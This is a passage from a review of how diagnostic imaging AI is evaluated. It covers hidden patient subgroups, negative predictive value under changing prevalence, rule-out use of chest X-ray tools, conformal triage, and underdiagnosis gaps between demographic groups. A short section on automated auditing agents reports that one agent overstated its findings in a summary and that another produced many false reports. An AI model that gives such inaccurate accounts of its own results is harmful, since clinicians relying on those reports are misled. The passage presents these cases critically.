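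A description that passes this test can help repair the model. Bissoto and colleagues noticed many pacemakers in A10. Since patients with a pacemaker often have heart disease, the model may have learned to treat the device as a sign of an enlarged heart, much as the pneumothorax model used drains. The researchers retrained the model with a method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest error, using membership of A10 to define the groups. They then tested it on the 200 test images labelled for the presence or absence of a pacemaker. Balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The experiment shows that a cluster can stand in for missing labels, but with so few images, a gain of about three points could easily be chance.

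### Automated auditing agents

Some researchers now ask a language model to run the whole search. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained models to predict death or disability after a stroke and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. In some copies, for example, the predicted risk was too low for a particular group of patients. GPT-6 Astra audited each copy three times. It could request predictions but was not told that there were flaws to find. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, while a script written by people who knew the three types of flaw found all 24. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, both in the flawed copies and in eight models without a planted flaw. The researchers could check 1,089 of its reports, and 60% of those failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real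 but small effects, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that was not in the model.

This is a careful test, with rules for judging the answers fixed in advance, but it covers an easier problem. The agent could describe any planted group using the 25 characteristics recorded for each patient, while a hidden group of X-rays has no such description. The agent also had no patient outcomes, so it could not have measured recall. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) likewise found that a few lines of code do as well as a language model once somebody knows what kind of problem to look for.

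ModelAuditor, an agent presented in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), tests how a model copes with changes to medical images rather than looking for weak groups of cases. It makes the images darker or blurrier, for example, and measures how much performance suffers. An audit takes about ten minutes and costs less than 50 cents, but the agent's explanations need checking. When a change in brightness reduced a skin cancer model's recall from 0.59 to 0.47, the agent wrote in its summary that the model would miss every third melanoma, although a recall of 0.47 means it would miss more than half.

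### A commercial model that passed

Hidden stratification affects some systems more than others. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested Annalise CXR, a commercial product that checks chest X-rays for 124 findings. They used the first of the three search methods. Three chest radiologists labelled 2,557 studies for pneumothorax, drains, fractures and air under the skin, and another doctor recorded whether the patient was upright. The team analysed simple pneumothoraces separately from tension pneumothoraces, in which the trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe to one side.

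| Studies included | Simple pneumothoraces | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 166 | 0.981 |
| No drain | 65 | 0.986 |
| No fracture or removed rib | 130 | 0.979 |
| No air under the skin | 96 | 0.983 |
| Patient not upright | 64 | 0.968 |

For tension pneumothorax, the AUROC was 0.997 overall and at least 0.995 in every group. The researchers had decided to call a group non-inferior if the whole confidence interval for its AUROC minus the overall AUROC lay above −0.05. All eight comparisons met this standard.

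The result for cases without drains matters most, because the model in the original study had failed on them. Seah and colleagues think their model does better because its developers labelled drains and fractures as separate findings during training, so it could learn to tell a drain from a pneumothorax. Performance dropped most in patients who were not upright, and position was the only one of the four traits without its own label in training. They regard this as circumstantial evidence for their explanation, since a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down.

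The maker, Annalise.ai, paid for the study, and nine of the 11 authors worked for it or were on secondment there. Oakden-Rayner, one of the other two, declared no interests. The test images came from the same population as the training images, though from different patients, and Seah and colleagues call for tests elsewhere. They also compared each group with the full test set, which includes that group, so any gap looks smaller than it would against the rest of the set.

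The bigger limitation is that they reported only AUROC. In the hip fracture study, recall was significantly lower for subtle fractures, but AUROC was not. A margin of 0.05 is also generous when the overall AUROC is 0.981, because it treats 0.931 as acceptable. In the earlier skin-fold example, a system with an AUROC of 0.95 detected no pneumothorax once false alarms had to stay below 5%. The AUROC for patients without a drain was 0.986, which is much more reassuring but guarantees a recall of only about 72% at a specificity of 95%. The true recall is probably well above that. Annalise.ai could settle this by publishing how many of the 65 simple pneumothoraces without a drain its product detected at the threshold hospitals use.

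## Judging how far a negative result can reassure

A patient whose X-ray the system has called negative wants to know how likely that result is to be wrong. To find out, they need the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of negative results that are correct, rather than recall. Hospitals also need the NPV before they allow rule-out use, in which a radiologist can skip an image or read it later if the AI result is negative.

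### How NPV depends on prevalence

The formula given earlier for enriched test sets also gives NPV from recall, specificity and prevalence. Suppose a poor system, with a recall of 50% and a specificity of 95%, tests 10,000 patients.

| Prevalence | Ill patients | Missed | Correct negatives | NPV | Always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 9,405 | 99.5% | 99% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 1,500 | 6,650 | 82% | 70% |

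At 1% prevalence, a patient with a negative result has only about a 0.5% chance of being ill. That is reassuring, but the chance was only 1% before the test. The system still misses half of the ill patients, and calling every patient negative without any examination would be right 99% of the time.

The negative likelihood ratio measures how much a negative result changes the odds of illness. It equals (1 − recall) / specificity, and multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a negative result. For this system the ratio is 0.50 / 0.95 = 0.53, so a negative result roughly halves the odds at any prevalence. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

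A model's NPV can change greatly with prevalence, even when its recall and specificity stay the same. In *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict from scans taken without contrast dye whether a tumour would take up the dye. Recall was 91.5% and specificity 74.4%. In the test set, 89.4% of scans showed a tumour that took up the dye, and the NPV was 0.51, so about half of the negative results were wrong. At a prevalence of 30%, which they consider realistic for follow-up scans, the same recall and specificity give an NPV of about 0.95.

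Chest X-ray studies differ just as widely. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of AI that separates normal X-rays from abnormal ones. It lists the four counts for each study, most of which the reviewers calculated from published percentages. The NPVs and likelihood ratios below are derived from those counts.

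| Setting | Abnormal X-rays | Recall | Missed | NPV | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several sites in India | 0.3% | 66.7% | 1,011 | 99.9% | 0.33 |
| Visa screening in the United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 96.2% | 749 | 99.9% | 0.05 |
| British hospitals | 85% | 99.6% | 13 | 97.8% | 0.004 |
| Danish hospitals | 72% | 99.1% | 10 | 92.3% | 0.03 |

The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays but still had an NPV of 99.9%, because only three X-rays in a thousand were abnormal. The Danish system missed fewer than 1% of abnormal X-rays and had the lowest NPV of the four. A buyer who compared these systems by NPV alone would get the order badly wrong, so reports of NPV should also give the recall, prevalence and number of missed cases.

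### Several NPVs at one threshold

NPV also differs between findings within one system. MedGemma, one of the small open models described earlier, detected 38% of pneumothoraces with a specificity of 95%, and 95% of atelectasis cases with a specificity of 32%. In a hospital where 1% of X-rays show a pneumothorax and 10% show atelectasis, its NPV would be higher for pneumothorax (99.3%), which it usually misses, than for atelectasis (98.2%), which it usually detects. The four commercial tools tested in Danish hospitals also had NPVs of 92% to 100% despite low recall on small findings.

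How far a negative result can reassure also depends on what counts as a miss. In the Dutch study *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, a commercial product classified 314 of 1,670 X-rays as normal at a cautious threshold. Of these, 254 were normal, 45 had clinically irrelevant findings, 11 had relevant ones and four had urgent ones. The NPV was 81% when every abnormality counted as a miss, 94% when clinically irrelevant findings were excluded, and 98% when only urgent and critical findings counted.

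The four urgent misses were not equally serious. One was a mass at the root of the lung, which a CT scan confirmed. The product looks for only ten abnormalities, and the researchers suspect the mass was not one of them. Another miss was a small nodule that earlier and later scans showed to be a lymph node. At the manufacturer's default threshold, the product would have removed 36% of the hospitals' X-rays from the radiologists' worklist instead of 15%, but it would have missed 28 urgent findings. It missed none of the 19 critical findings at either threshold, but with so few cases, by the rule of three, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 15%.

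How far a negative result can reassure can also differ between patient groups. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses Swedish screening mammograms to estimate what would happen if an AI product cleared half of the cancer-free exams and one radiologist read the rest. The AI threshold was the same for all women. The paper reports recall, specificity and prevalence by breast density, from which the NPVs can be calculated.

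| Breast density | Prevalence | Recall | Specificity | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7.5% | 3.4% | 82% | 95% | 99.3% |
| 7.5% to 22% | 3.2% | 72% | 94% | 99.0% |
| 22% to 46% | 3.1% | 61% | 94% | 98.7% |
| Over 46% | 3.4% | 52% | 94% | 98.2% |

Recall is 30 percentage points lower for the densest breasts than for the least dense, while NPV is only about one point lower. That one point raises a woman's chance of having cancer after a negative result from one in 150 to about one in 56. The AI did not create this gap, since recall in each group was almost the same for the radiologist alone. The dataset probably contains a higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening would, so real NPVs would be higher for everyone, but a negative result would still be less reliable for women with dense breasts.

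### What a rule-out system adds to a radiologist's misses

In rule-out use, a patient counts as negative if either the AI or the radiologist classifies them as negative. The two together therefore cannot detect more cases than the AI alone. The hospital's loss of recall depends on which cases the AI misses. Suppose a radiologist detects 80 of 100 cancers and the AI detects 95. If the radiologist would have missed the AI's five missed cancers anyway, the combination still detects 80. If the radiologist would have caught all five, the combination detects 75.

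Mastrianni and colleagues prove a general version of this for several statistical models. A rule-out combination does better the more the AI and the radiologist agree about ill patients, and the less they agree about healthy ones. In the Swedish data, ruling out half of the cancer-free exams lowered recall by at most 0.2 percentage points in any density group. On an American dataset, a weaker algorithm lowered the radiologists' recall from 76% to 70% when it ruled out half of the cancer-free images, and to 62% when it ruled out 70% of them.

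An evaluation of a rule-out system should therefore list the AI's misses and record which ones the radiologist's report caught. Two Danish studies of chest X-rays come close to this.

### The Danish rule-out studies

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues ran a commercial product that labelled X-rays of 1,529 patients from four hospitals as either "high-confidence normal" or not. It applied the "high-confidence normal" label to 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, which gives the NPV of 92.3% in the earlier table.

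That figure makes the product look worse than it was. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023) describes the ten misses. Nine were minor findings, such as an extra rib or slight wear in the spine. The tenth was a faint pneumonia in a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness. The radiologist's report had also missed it, but a CT scan five hours later showed it. If only critical findings count, 129 of the 130 negative results were correct.

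The comparison with radiologists overstates the product's advantage. Its recall was 99.1% for any abnormality and 99.8% for critical ones, compared with 72.3% and 93.5% for the hospitals' reports. But radiologists often leave out findings that don't matter, and the product reached its recall by not labelling 72% of the normal X-rays as normal. It could have reported only 7.8% of all X-rays on its own, or 11.6% of those from outpatients.

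RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes a second study by the same group, which looked for a more useful threshold. Using a list of harmless findings agreed in advance, two chest radiologists labelled the X-rays of 1,961 patients, 1,231 as remarkable and 730 as unremarkable. The manufacturer scaled the product's 85 predictions and took the highest as a single score. The researchers then measured specificity at three levels of recall. The counts and NPVs in the table are calculated from their percentages.

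| Recall | Specificity | Remarkable X-rays missed | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | NPV | Share of all X-rays cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 1 | 179 | 99.4% | 9% |
| 99.0% | 47.1% | 12 | 344 | 96.6% | 18% |
| 98.0% | 52.7% | 25 | 385 | 93.9% | 21% |

Relaxing the threshold from a recall of 99.9% to 99.0% nearly doubles the number of X-rays that radiologists could skip. Relaxing it one step further is a poor trade-off, because it clears 41 more unremarkable X-rays but misses 13 more remarkable ones, so about one in four of the additional negative results is wrong. The NPV of 93.9% hides this because it averages these results with the safer ones from stricter thresholds.

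The most instructive part of the study is a comparison at equal recall. The hospitals' own reports had missed 158 of the remarkable X-rays, a recall of 87.2%. The researchers set the product's threshold so that it missed 158 as well. A chest radiologist who did not know whether the AI or the report had missed a finding then graded each miss:

- Clinically insignificant: the radiologist would mention the finding but expect nobody to act on it.
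- Clinically significant: the radiologist would expect some action.
- Critical: the radiologist would phone the referring doctor at once, check that somebody had already acted, or state in the report that the patient needs follow-up imaging.

The product's critical misses made up 2.2% of the remarkable X-rays, or about 27 patients, compared with 1.1%, or about 14, for the reports. Recall was identical despite this difference because a missed scar and a missed tumour each count as one miss. Plesner attributes the difference to radiologists interpreting an X-ray in the light of the patient's situation, which the product has no information about. A radiologist's misses therefore include many findings that did not matter for that patient, while the product's misses depend more on how visible the finding is. He concludes that a system that issues normal reports on its own needs a higher recall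 than radiologists have.

At a recall of 98% or more, the product had fewer critical misses than the reports, but it still missed some important findings. At 98.0% it missed a tumour that resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining, which the radiologist had reported and referred for a CT scan. The stricter thresholds would have caught it. At every threshold the product missed a faint new rib fracture, which the report had also missed. A recall of 99.9% allows only one miss among 1,231 X-rays, so the product's only miss at that threshold was a critical one.

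The researchers chose these thresholds using the same X-rays on which they measured performance, so a hospital should expect somewhat worse results. Plesner himself wants a prospective trial before hospitals adopt the method widely.

### The case for and against automatic normal reports

The main argument for letting AI report normal X-rays without a radiologist is that radiologists' reports are often late. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30% shortage of radiologists in the United Kingdom and an estimated 330,000 X-rays that have waited more than 30 days. Some of those will show a cancer. If software took the normal X-rays off the list, radiologists could reach the abnormal ones sooner. A fair comparison would therefore count the harm from delay as well as from missed findings.

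British data suggest that this could work for patients referred by general practitioners and outpatient clinics. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) tested qXR on 522 X-rays from such patients, of which 88% were normal. qXR classified 348 as normal, 346 of them correctly, for an NPV of 99.4%. One of the two misses was a lung nodule that turned out to be cancer, though a newer version detected it. At the same recall and specificity, the NPV would drop to 89% if only 25% of X-rays were normal. Five of the seven authors worked for the manufacturer, and the recall of 97% is based on only 64 abnormal X-rays.

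Low prevalence makes NPV look good, but it also means that a system misses fewer abnormal X-rays. With a recall of 99%, it misses about 1.2 per 1,000 X-rays if 12% are abnormal, and 6.3 per 1,000 if 63% are. The system can also clear more X-rays when fewer are abnormal. It is therefore more sensible to start with outpatients than with an emergency department.

Vasilev and colleagues go further and conclude that AI is ready to sort chest X-rays in clinical practice. In Moscow, which has tested AI in routine imaging on a large scale, a sorting system cut costs by 43.7% over five months. They also propose having two independent products check each X-ray and sending it to a radiologist if either flags it. However, they rate the certainty of their evidence as low, and parts of their summary are unreliable. They list the share of X-rays sorted automatically as 28% for the 2023 Danish study and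 53% for the Dutch one, but those are shares of the normal X-rays. The shares of all X-rays were about 8% and 19%. Their "weighted average" of 42.3% is the unweighted mean of the 12 percentages in their table.

The Moscow result, the source of much of the reviewers' optimism, is also hard to accept as it stands. Several of the reviewers carried out that study themselves. According to the review, the system sorted 575,549 screening X-rays without a single false alarm. It also says that 45% of them were abnormal, but its introduction puts the usual share for chest X-rays at 1% to 20%. The study may have counted an X-ray as abnormal whenever the AI flagged it, which would rule out false alarms by definition.

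Nash and colleagues are more cautious, and several of their objections would remain even if the software made no errors. Doctors have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. Changes that are expected after an operation or in an elderly patient with chronic lung disease would be alarming in a healthy 20-year-old. A patient with a normal X-ray can also be ill. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan, and a report containing only the word "normal" could lead the doctor not to order one.

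Errors would also be harder to notice. Hospitals usually find mistakes when a second radiologist disagrees with the first, but no radiologist would read the X-rays that the AI cleared. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists check a random sample of them. The sample would have to be fairly large, since finding no errors in 300 X-rays is still compatible with an error rate of 1%. Nash and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

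These objections are better reasons to restrict automatic reports than to ban them. A hospital could limit them to adult outpatients without worrying symptoms, set the threshold for close to 99.9% recall, and audit continuously. The work saved would then be far below the headline percentages.

### What regulators had authorised by late 2026

European certification already covers some automatic reports. Nash and colleagues note that Oxipit received the first CE mark, which allows a device to be sold in the European Union, for software that autonomously reports chest X-rays showing no abnormality. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, writes that Vara obtained a similar certificate for normal breast screening exams in September 2026, valid in 32 European countries. These certificates permit the software's use but do not show how many hospitals have adopted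 it.

British law still forbids fully automated reporting. The regulations on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off each report, and data protection law would give patients a right to opt out of a fully automated diagnosis.

In the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each image, Mastrianni and colleagues describe the authorised devices as mainly aids to diagnosis or tools for deciding which images to read first. Recent decisions fit that description. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports a September 2026 clearance for software that marks suspected abnormalities. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, describes a more ambitious product that would draft preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings. The FDA gave it a breakthrough designation in June 2026, which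 speeds up the agency's review but does not allow the company to sell the product.

A product's certificate for one purpose does not cover its use for another. The product in the 2024 Danish study was authorised to detect abnormalities, but the researchers used it off-label to rule them out. The Dutch researchers did the same with their product.

### Thresholds that look perfect until they move

A manufacturer or hospital can choose a threshold at which the system clears no ill patients in the data at hand, but the same threshold may clear some ill patients later. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* with BRAVE, a model that examines microscope slides of breast tissue. For each task, they chose a threshold with an NPV of 1.0 on their own past cases and applied it unchanged to new patients at three centres.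 The model ran in the background and did not affect anyone's care.

| Task | NPV when chosen | NPV in new patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer in biopsies before surgery | 1.0 | 0.953 |
| HER2 (a protein that guides treatment) in biopsies | 1.0 | 0.957 |
| Cancer in frozen tissue during surgery | 1.0 | 0.973 |
| Tumour type after surgery | 1.0 | 1.000 |

An NPV of 0.953 means about one in 21 of the cleared biopsies contained cancer. Xu and colleagues describe the cleared biopsies as safely excluded from review, which is difficult to defend. Doctors rely on the biopsy to settle whether a patient has breast cancer, so a woman with a false negative may not get another test for some time.

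The drop should not have been a surprise, because the perfect NPV for frozen tissue came from only 68 cleared cases, none of them malignant. By the rule of three, up to about 4% of such negative results could still have been wrong. When the team applied the threshold to 1,994 past cases from other hospitals, the model cleared 1,062, of which about 12 were malignant. That is an NPV of 0.989, meaning 1.1% of the negative results were wrong. In the new patients, 2.7% were wrong. Both error rates are within the range that the original 68 cases allowed.

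Prevalence may also have differed between the two sets of patients, and the model may rank cases less well at a new centre. For biopsies, its AUROC fell from 1.000 on the original test cases to 0.975 on the new patients. Whatever the cause, a hospital should set a rule-out threshold using the lower end of the confidence interval for NPV rather than the observed value. To support a claim that NPV is at least 99%, it would need about 300 cleared cases without an error, ideally from its own patients.

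### When there are too few positive cases to set a threshold

Some systems avoid a single fixed threshold and refer uncertain cases to a human. Conformal prediction is a popular way to do this because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. For each patient, the system returns a set of possible answers, which can contain "ill", "not ill", both or neither. It uses patients with known outcomes to decide how inclusive the sets must be to contain the true answer for, say, 90% of patients. In conformal triage, the system releases a patient without review if the set contains only "not ill", and refers everyone else to a doctor.

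The guarantee covers all patients together. It permits errors for 10% of patients, and if 22.8% of patients are ill, those errors could all fall on the ill. The sets would then contain the true answer for only 1 − 0.10 / 0.228 = 56% of ill patients. This is the same calculation as the worst case for a patient group at the start, with ill patients as the group.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, measured how close a real model comes to this. The model predicts death within two years from clinical data on people with lung cancer. Its developers had trained it on one group of patients, and Li and colleagues applied it to 123 others, of whom 28 died. They split these patients at random into three parts, one to adjust the predictions to the new death rate, one to set the thresholds and one to count the errors,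 and repeated this 200 times.

| Method | Patients sent to review | Share of those who died that the system had released |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, unadjusted predictions | 100% | 0% |
| One threshold, adjusted predictions | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Separate thresholds for deaths and survivors | 95.6% | 1.7% |

With adjusted predictions, doctors would review fewer than half of the patients, and the prediction sets contained the true answer for 91% of all patients, so the method does very well on workload and on its guarantee. But in a typical test group of 61 patients, the system released about 35 without review, and about five of those died within two years. The single threshold worked well for survivors because they were most of the patients and so largely determined it.

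Separate thresholds protect the patients who died, but mostly by sending almost everybody to review, because there are too few deaths to learn from. To set a threshold with a 10% error rate for one class, the method needs at least nine patients of that class. With eight or fewer, it cannot exclude "ill" from any patient's set, so it releases nobody. Each random split of the data used 31 patients to set the thresholds. On average, about seven of them had died, and in 77% of splits fewer than nine had.

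Using more patients to set the thresholds helped only a little. With 61 instead of 31, nearly every split had enough deaths, but the system still sent 85% of patients to review and released 6.6% of those who died. The larger group also left only 31 patients for counting errors. A stricter error rate of 1% would require at least 99 ill patients instead of nine.

The audit covers one small group of patients, its results varied widely between splits, and it concerns predictions of death rather than findings on an image. A second model, which used measurements from scans, released 41% of the patients who died, both with and without adjustment of its predictions. But the minimum numbers follow from the method, so they would apply equally to pneumothorax. A hospital that has seen only a handful of cases must either release patients at unknown risk or review nearly everyone, whatever threshold it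 chooses.

### How clinicians respond to a negative result

All of these calculations assume that doctors read images the same way with the AI as without it. The Danish, Dutch and British evaluations used past X-rays, and BRAVE's predictions for new patients were not shown to doctors, so no doctor relied on a false negative. Mastrianni and colleagues make the same assumption in their estimates but call it unlikely, because radiologists change their thresholds when prevalence changes.

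When AI rules out normal X-rays, radiologists see a higher proportion of abnormal ones. In the 2024 Danish study, at a recall of 98%, the share of remarkable X-rays on the radiologists' list would rise from 63% to 78%. Radiologists might then start to see abnormalities in normal X-rays. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray will lose confidence in calling one normal, and that trainees will never gain that confidence. They suggest leaving a random selection of normal X-rays on the list.

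The opposite problem arises when radiologists still read the images the AI has not flagged. Triage tools often send an alert for a positive result and nothing for a negative one, but a radiologist who knows the tool is running can take the missing alert as reassurance. With BriefCase's published recall and specificity and a prevalence of 1%, only about one in 1,500 X-rays without an alert would show a pneumothorax. A radiologist who has learned this from experience may look less carefully and overlook the few pneumothoraces the AI missed.

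Xu and colleagues had eight pathologists judge the same slides with and without BRAVE's predictions, at least four weeks apart. With the predictions, their balanced accuracy rose from 88.5% to 95.1%, they worked faster, and their average confidence rose from 8.1 to 9.2. These results are good evidence that accurate predictions help, especially for less experienced pathologists, but weak evidence about false reassurance. In the biopsy task, BRAVE's own balanced accuracy was 100%, so the pathologists never saw a false negative. In the other two tasks BRAVE did make errors, but the averages combine those cases with the ones it got right.

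An average like this can improve even when false reassurance does harm. Suppose an AI flags 80 of 100 cancers. Without the AI, doctors detect 70 of those 80 and 14 of the other 20, for a total of 84. With it, they detect 79 of the flagged cancers but only 8 of the others, for a total of 87. Overall recall has risen by three percentage points, but recall on the cancers the AI missed has fallen from 70% to 40%.

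To detect such a drop, researchers would need to report results separately for the cancers the AI missed and include enough of them. They could compare doctors who see no AI result, doctors who see an explicit negative result, and doctors who know the AI is running but get no alert. For 80% power to detect a drop from 70% to 40% between two of these conditions, each condition would need about 42 cancers that the AI had missed. If the AI detects 80% of cancers, each condition would need about 210 cancers in total to include that many misses.

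## Comparing patient groups and interpreting the gaps

A false negative does the most harm when a system finds nothing at all wrong with an ill patient, because nobody then has a reason to look again. Several audits have checked whether AI makes this mistake more often for some patient groups than for others, and most have found that it does. Explaining these gaps has been harder than finding them, but the right remedy depends on the cause. A new threshold can close some gaps, while others require better labels, images or models.

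### The underdiagnosis rate

The underdiagnosis rate is the share of ill patients whom a system calls healthy. Researchers usually calculate it from "no finding", a label used in chest X-ray datasets for images that show none of the listed abnormalities. Unlike in most tests, a positive result for this label means that the system found nothing wrong, so a false positive is an ill patient whom the system called healthy. If 800 patients in a group are ill and the system returns "no finding" for 120 of them, the label's false-positive rate, and therefore the group's underdiagnosis rate, is 120 / 800, or 15%.

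The false-negative rate for "no finding" is the overdiagnosis rate, the share of healthy patients the system labels as ill. Neither this rate nor the underdiagnosis rate, the share of ill patients it labels as healthy, depends on which illness the system reports. If the system misses a pneumothorax but reports an enlarged heart, the patient does not count as underdiagnosed, so an evaluation still needs the recall for each finding.

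### The 2021 audit

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) began this kind of audit in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained image classifiers on three public collections (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14) and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images. For each collection, they chose the threshold with the highest F1 and applied it to all patients.

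Only MIMIC-CXR records race and insurance. In that dataset, the classifier missed illness more often in women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates of missed illness in CheXpert and the combined data, but in ChestX-ray14 men and patients over 80 did. ChestX-ray14 comes from a research hospital that admits only people with illnesses it is studying, and the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80.

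The confidence intervals in this audit measure only how much the results varied between versions of the same classifier. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained each classifier five times from different random starting points and tested all five versions on the same patients. The intervals therefore leave out how much the results might change with different patients, which is the larger uncertainty for a small group.

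Audits outside radiology have also found gaps. *Evaluate underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis bias of deep learning model on primary open-angle glaucoma* (2023) reports gaps for women and people under 60, though from only one dataset. In *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions*, an algorithm underdiagnosed children from marginalised groups, whereas the original diagnostic measures overdiagnosed children. According to the study, the likely reason was the high prevalence of autism in the sample.

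### An expert-level model with larger gaps than radiologists

A newer kind of model, CheXzero, might have avoided the problem. It learned from pairs of X-rays and written reports, without labels for individual findings, so in theory it had less opportunity to copy labelling errors. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it on five collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*.

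On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero had an AUROC of 0.92 for enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the space between the lungs), 0.94 for effusion and 0.92 for lung opacity. It matched or outperformed three radiologists. But the differences in missed cases between sexes, age groups and racial groups were larger for the model than for the radiologists, and the largest differences were between white men and Black women.

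The p-values for these comparisons are as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which seems too small for the number of patients. About 5% of CheXpert's images come from Black patients. If the sample resembles the whole collection, about 36 of its 666 images come from Black patients, and even fewer come from Black women with any given finding. The tests probably compared 1,000 random resamples of the same images. Researchers can make such p-values as small as they like by drawing more resamples.

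The result for "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR is more convincing. The underdiagnosis rate was about 20 percentage points higher in women aged 18 to 40 than in women over 80. Each group had more than 25,000 images, so chance cannot explain a gap of that size. Groups in which the model missed more illness had fewer false alarms, as in the 2021 audit.

Yang and colleagues also looked at 48 findings in PadChest, the Spanish collection. The gap between women and men exceeded five points for 31 findings, and the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45. For tracheostomy tubes (breathing tubes through the neck), the age gap was 100 points, meaning the model missed every case in one age group and none in the other. Only 163 images showed one of these tubes, and if the patients' ages were typical of PadChest, about 14 of the images came from the younger group.

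### One threshold or poorer discrimination

Two problems can produce the same gap in missed illness between groups. Scores may run lower in one group for both ill and healthy patients, so that a shared threshold misses more of the ill ones. Or the model may be worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones in that group. In the invented example below, scores in every group follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the system calls a patient ill if the score is above 1.

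| Group | Mean score, healthy | Mean score, ill | Recall | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 84% | 16% | 0.92 |
| B | −0.5 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% | 0.92 |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | 69% | 16% | 0.86 |

Groups B and C have the same recall, so they would look equally disadvantaged in a table of missed illness, even though the model separates ill from healthy patients as well in B as in A. A threshold of 0.5 would give B the same recall and false-alarm rate as A. In C, that threshold would also raise recall to 84%, but the false-alarm rate would rise to 31%.

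Evaluators can separate the two explanations by comparing recall at the same false-alarm rate in every group, with each group's threshold set on data not used for the comparison. If the gap disappears, the shared threshold caused it; otherwise, the model discriminates less well in the group with lower recall. Comparing AUROCs is quicker but less reliable, because two groups with equal AUROCs can still differ in recall at the false-alarm rates a hospital would accept.

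In both audits, missed illness and false alarms moved in opposite directions, which resembles Group B more than Group C. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues interpreted this as selective underdiagnosis, reasoning that random errors would increase both together. They were right about random error, but a threshold that falls differently on each group also produces this pattern. Both effects may be present, and measuring the size of each would require recall at matched false-alarm rates.

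A missed illness does the patient just as much harm when the cause is a threshold effect, but a threshold effect is easier to fix, at least in principle, because the hospital can change the threshold without retraining the model.

### Objections to separate thresholds

Giving each group its own threshold has drawbacks, several of which Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues describe. Small groups have too few cases to set a threshold reliably, and combining traits multiplies the number of thresholds. The hospital would also need to know each patient's group, but people do not always report their race or ethnicity consistently. If the recall of two groups differs at every false-alarm rate, no pair of thresholds can make both error rates equal, and the hospital could equalize them only by deliberately making worse decisions for one group. These objections seem weaker for age, which hospitals record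 reliably and which showed some of the largest gaps.

Evaluators also have to decide which rate should be equal across groups. In the 2021 audit, the share of "no finding" results that were wrong (1 minus the NPV) followed a different pattern, and tended to be lower for women than for men and for younger patients than for older ones. Two invented groups of 1,000 patients show how this can happen.

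| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 400 | 800 |
| Ill patients the system misses | 80 (20%) | 80 (10%) |
| Healthy patients the system clears | 540 of 600 | 150 of 200 |
| Share of "no finding" results that are wrong | 13% | 35% |

An ill younger patient is twice as likely to be missed, but a younger patient who gets a "no finding" result has more reason to trust it. When prevalence differs between groups, no imperfect system can equalise all three of the missed illness rate, the false alarm rate and the share of negative results that are wrong. For a system that decides who sees a doctor first, the missed illness rate seems the right priority. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that a group should not have to accept a higher rate merely because its members are ill less often.

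### Published replies to the audit

The journal that published the 2021 audit later printed two critical replies. *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias by machine learning algorithms* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022) focuses on other differences between the groups that might explain the gaps. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) distinguishes three such differences: groups can differ in their make-up, for example in age; they can differ in how common each disease is; and doctors may have mislabelled one group more often than another.

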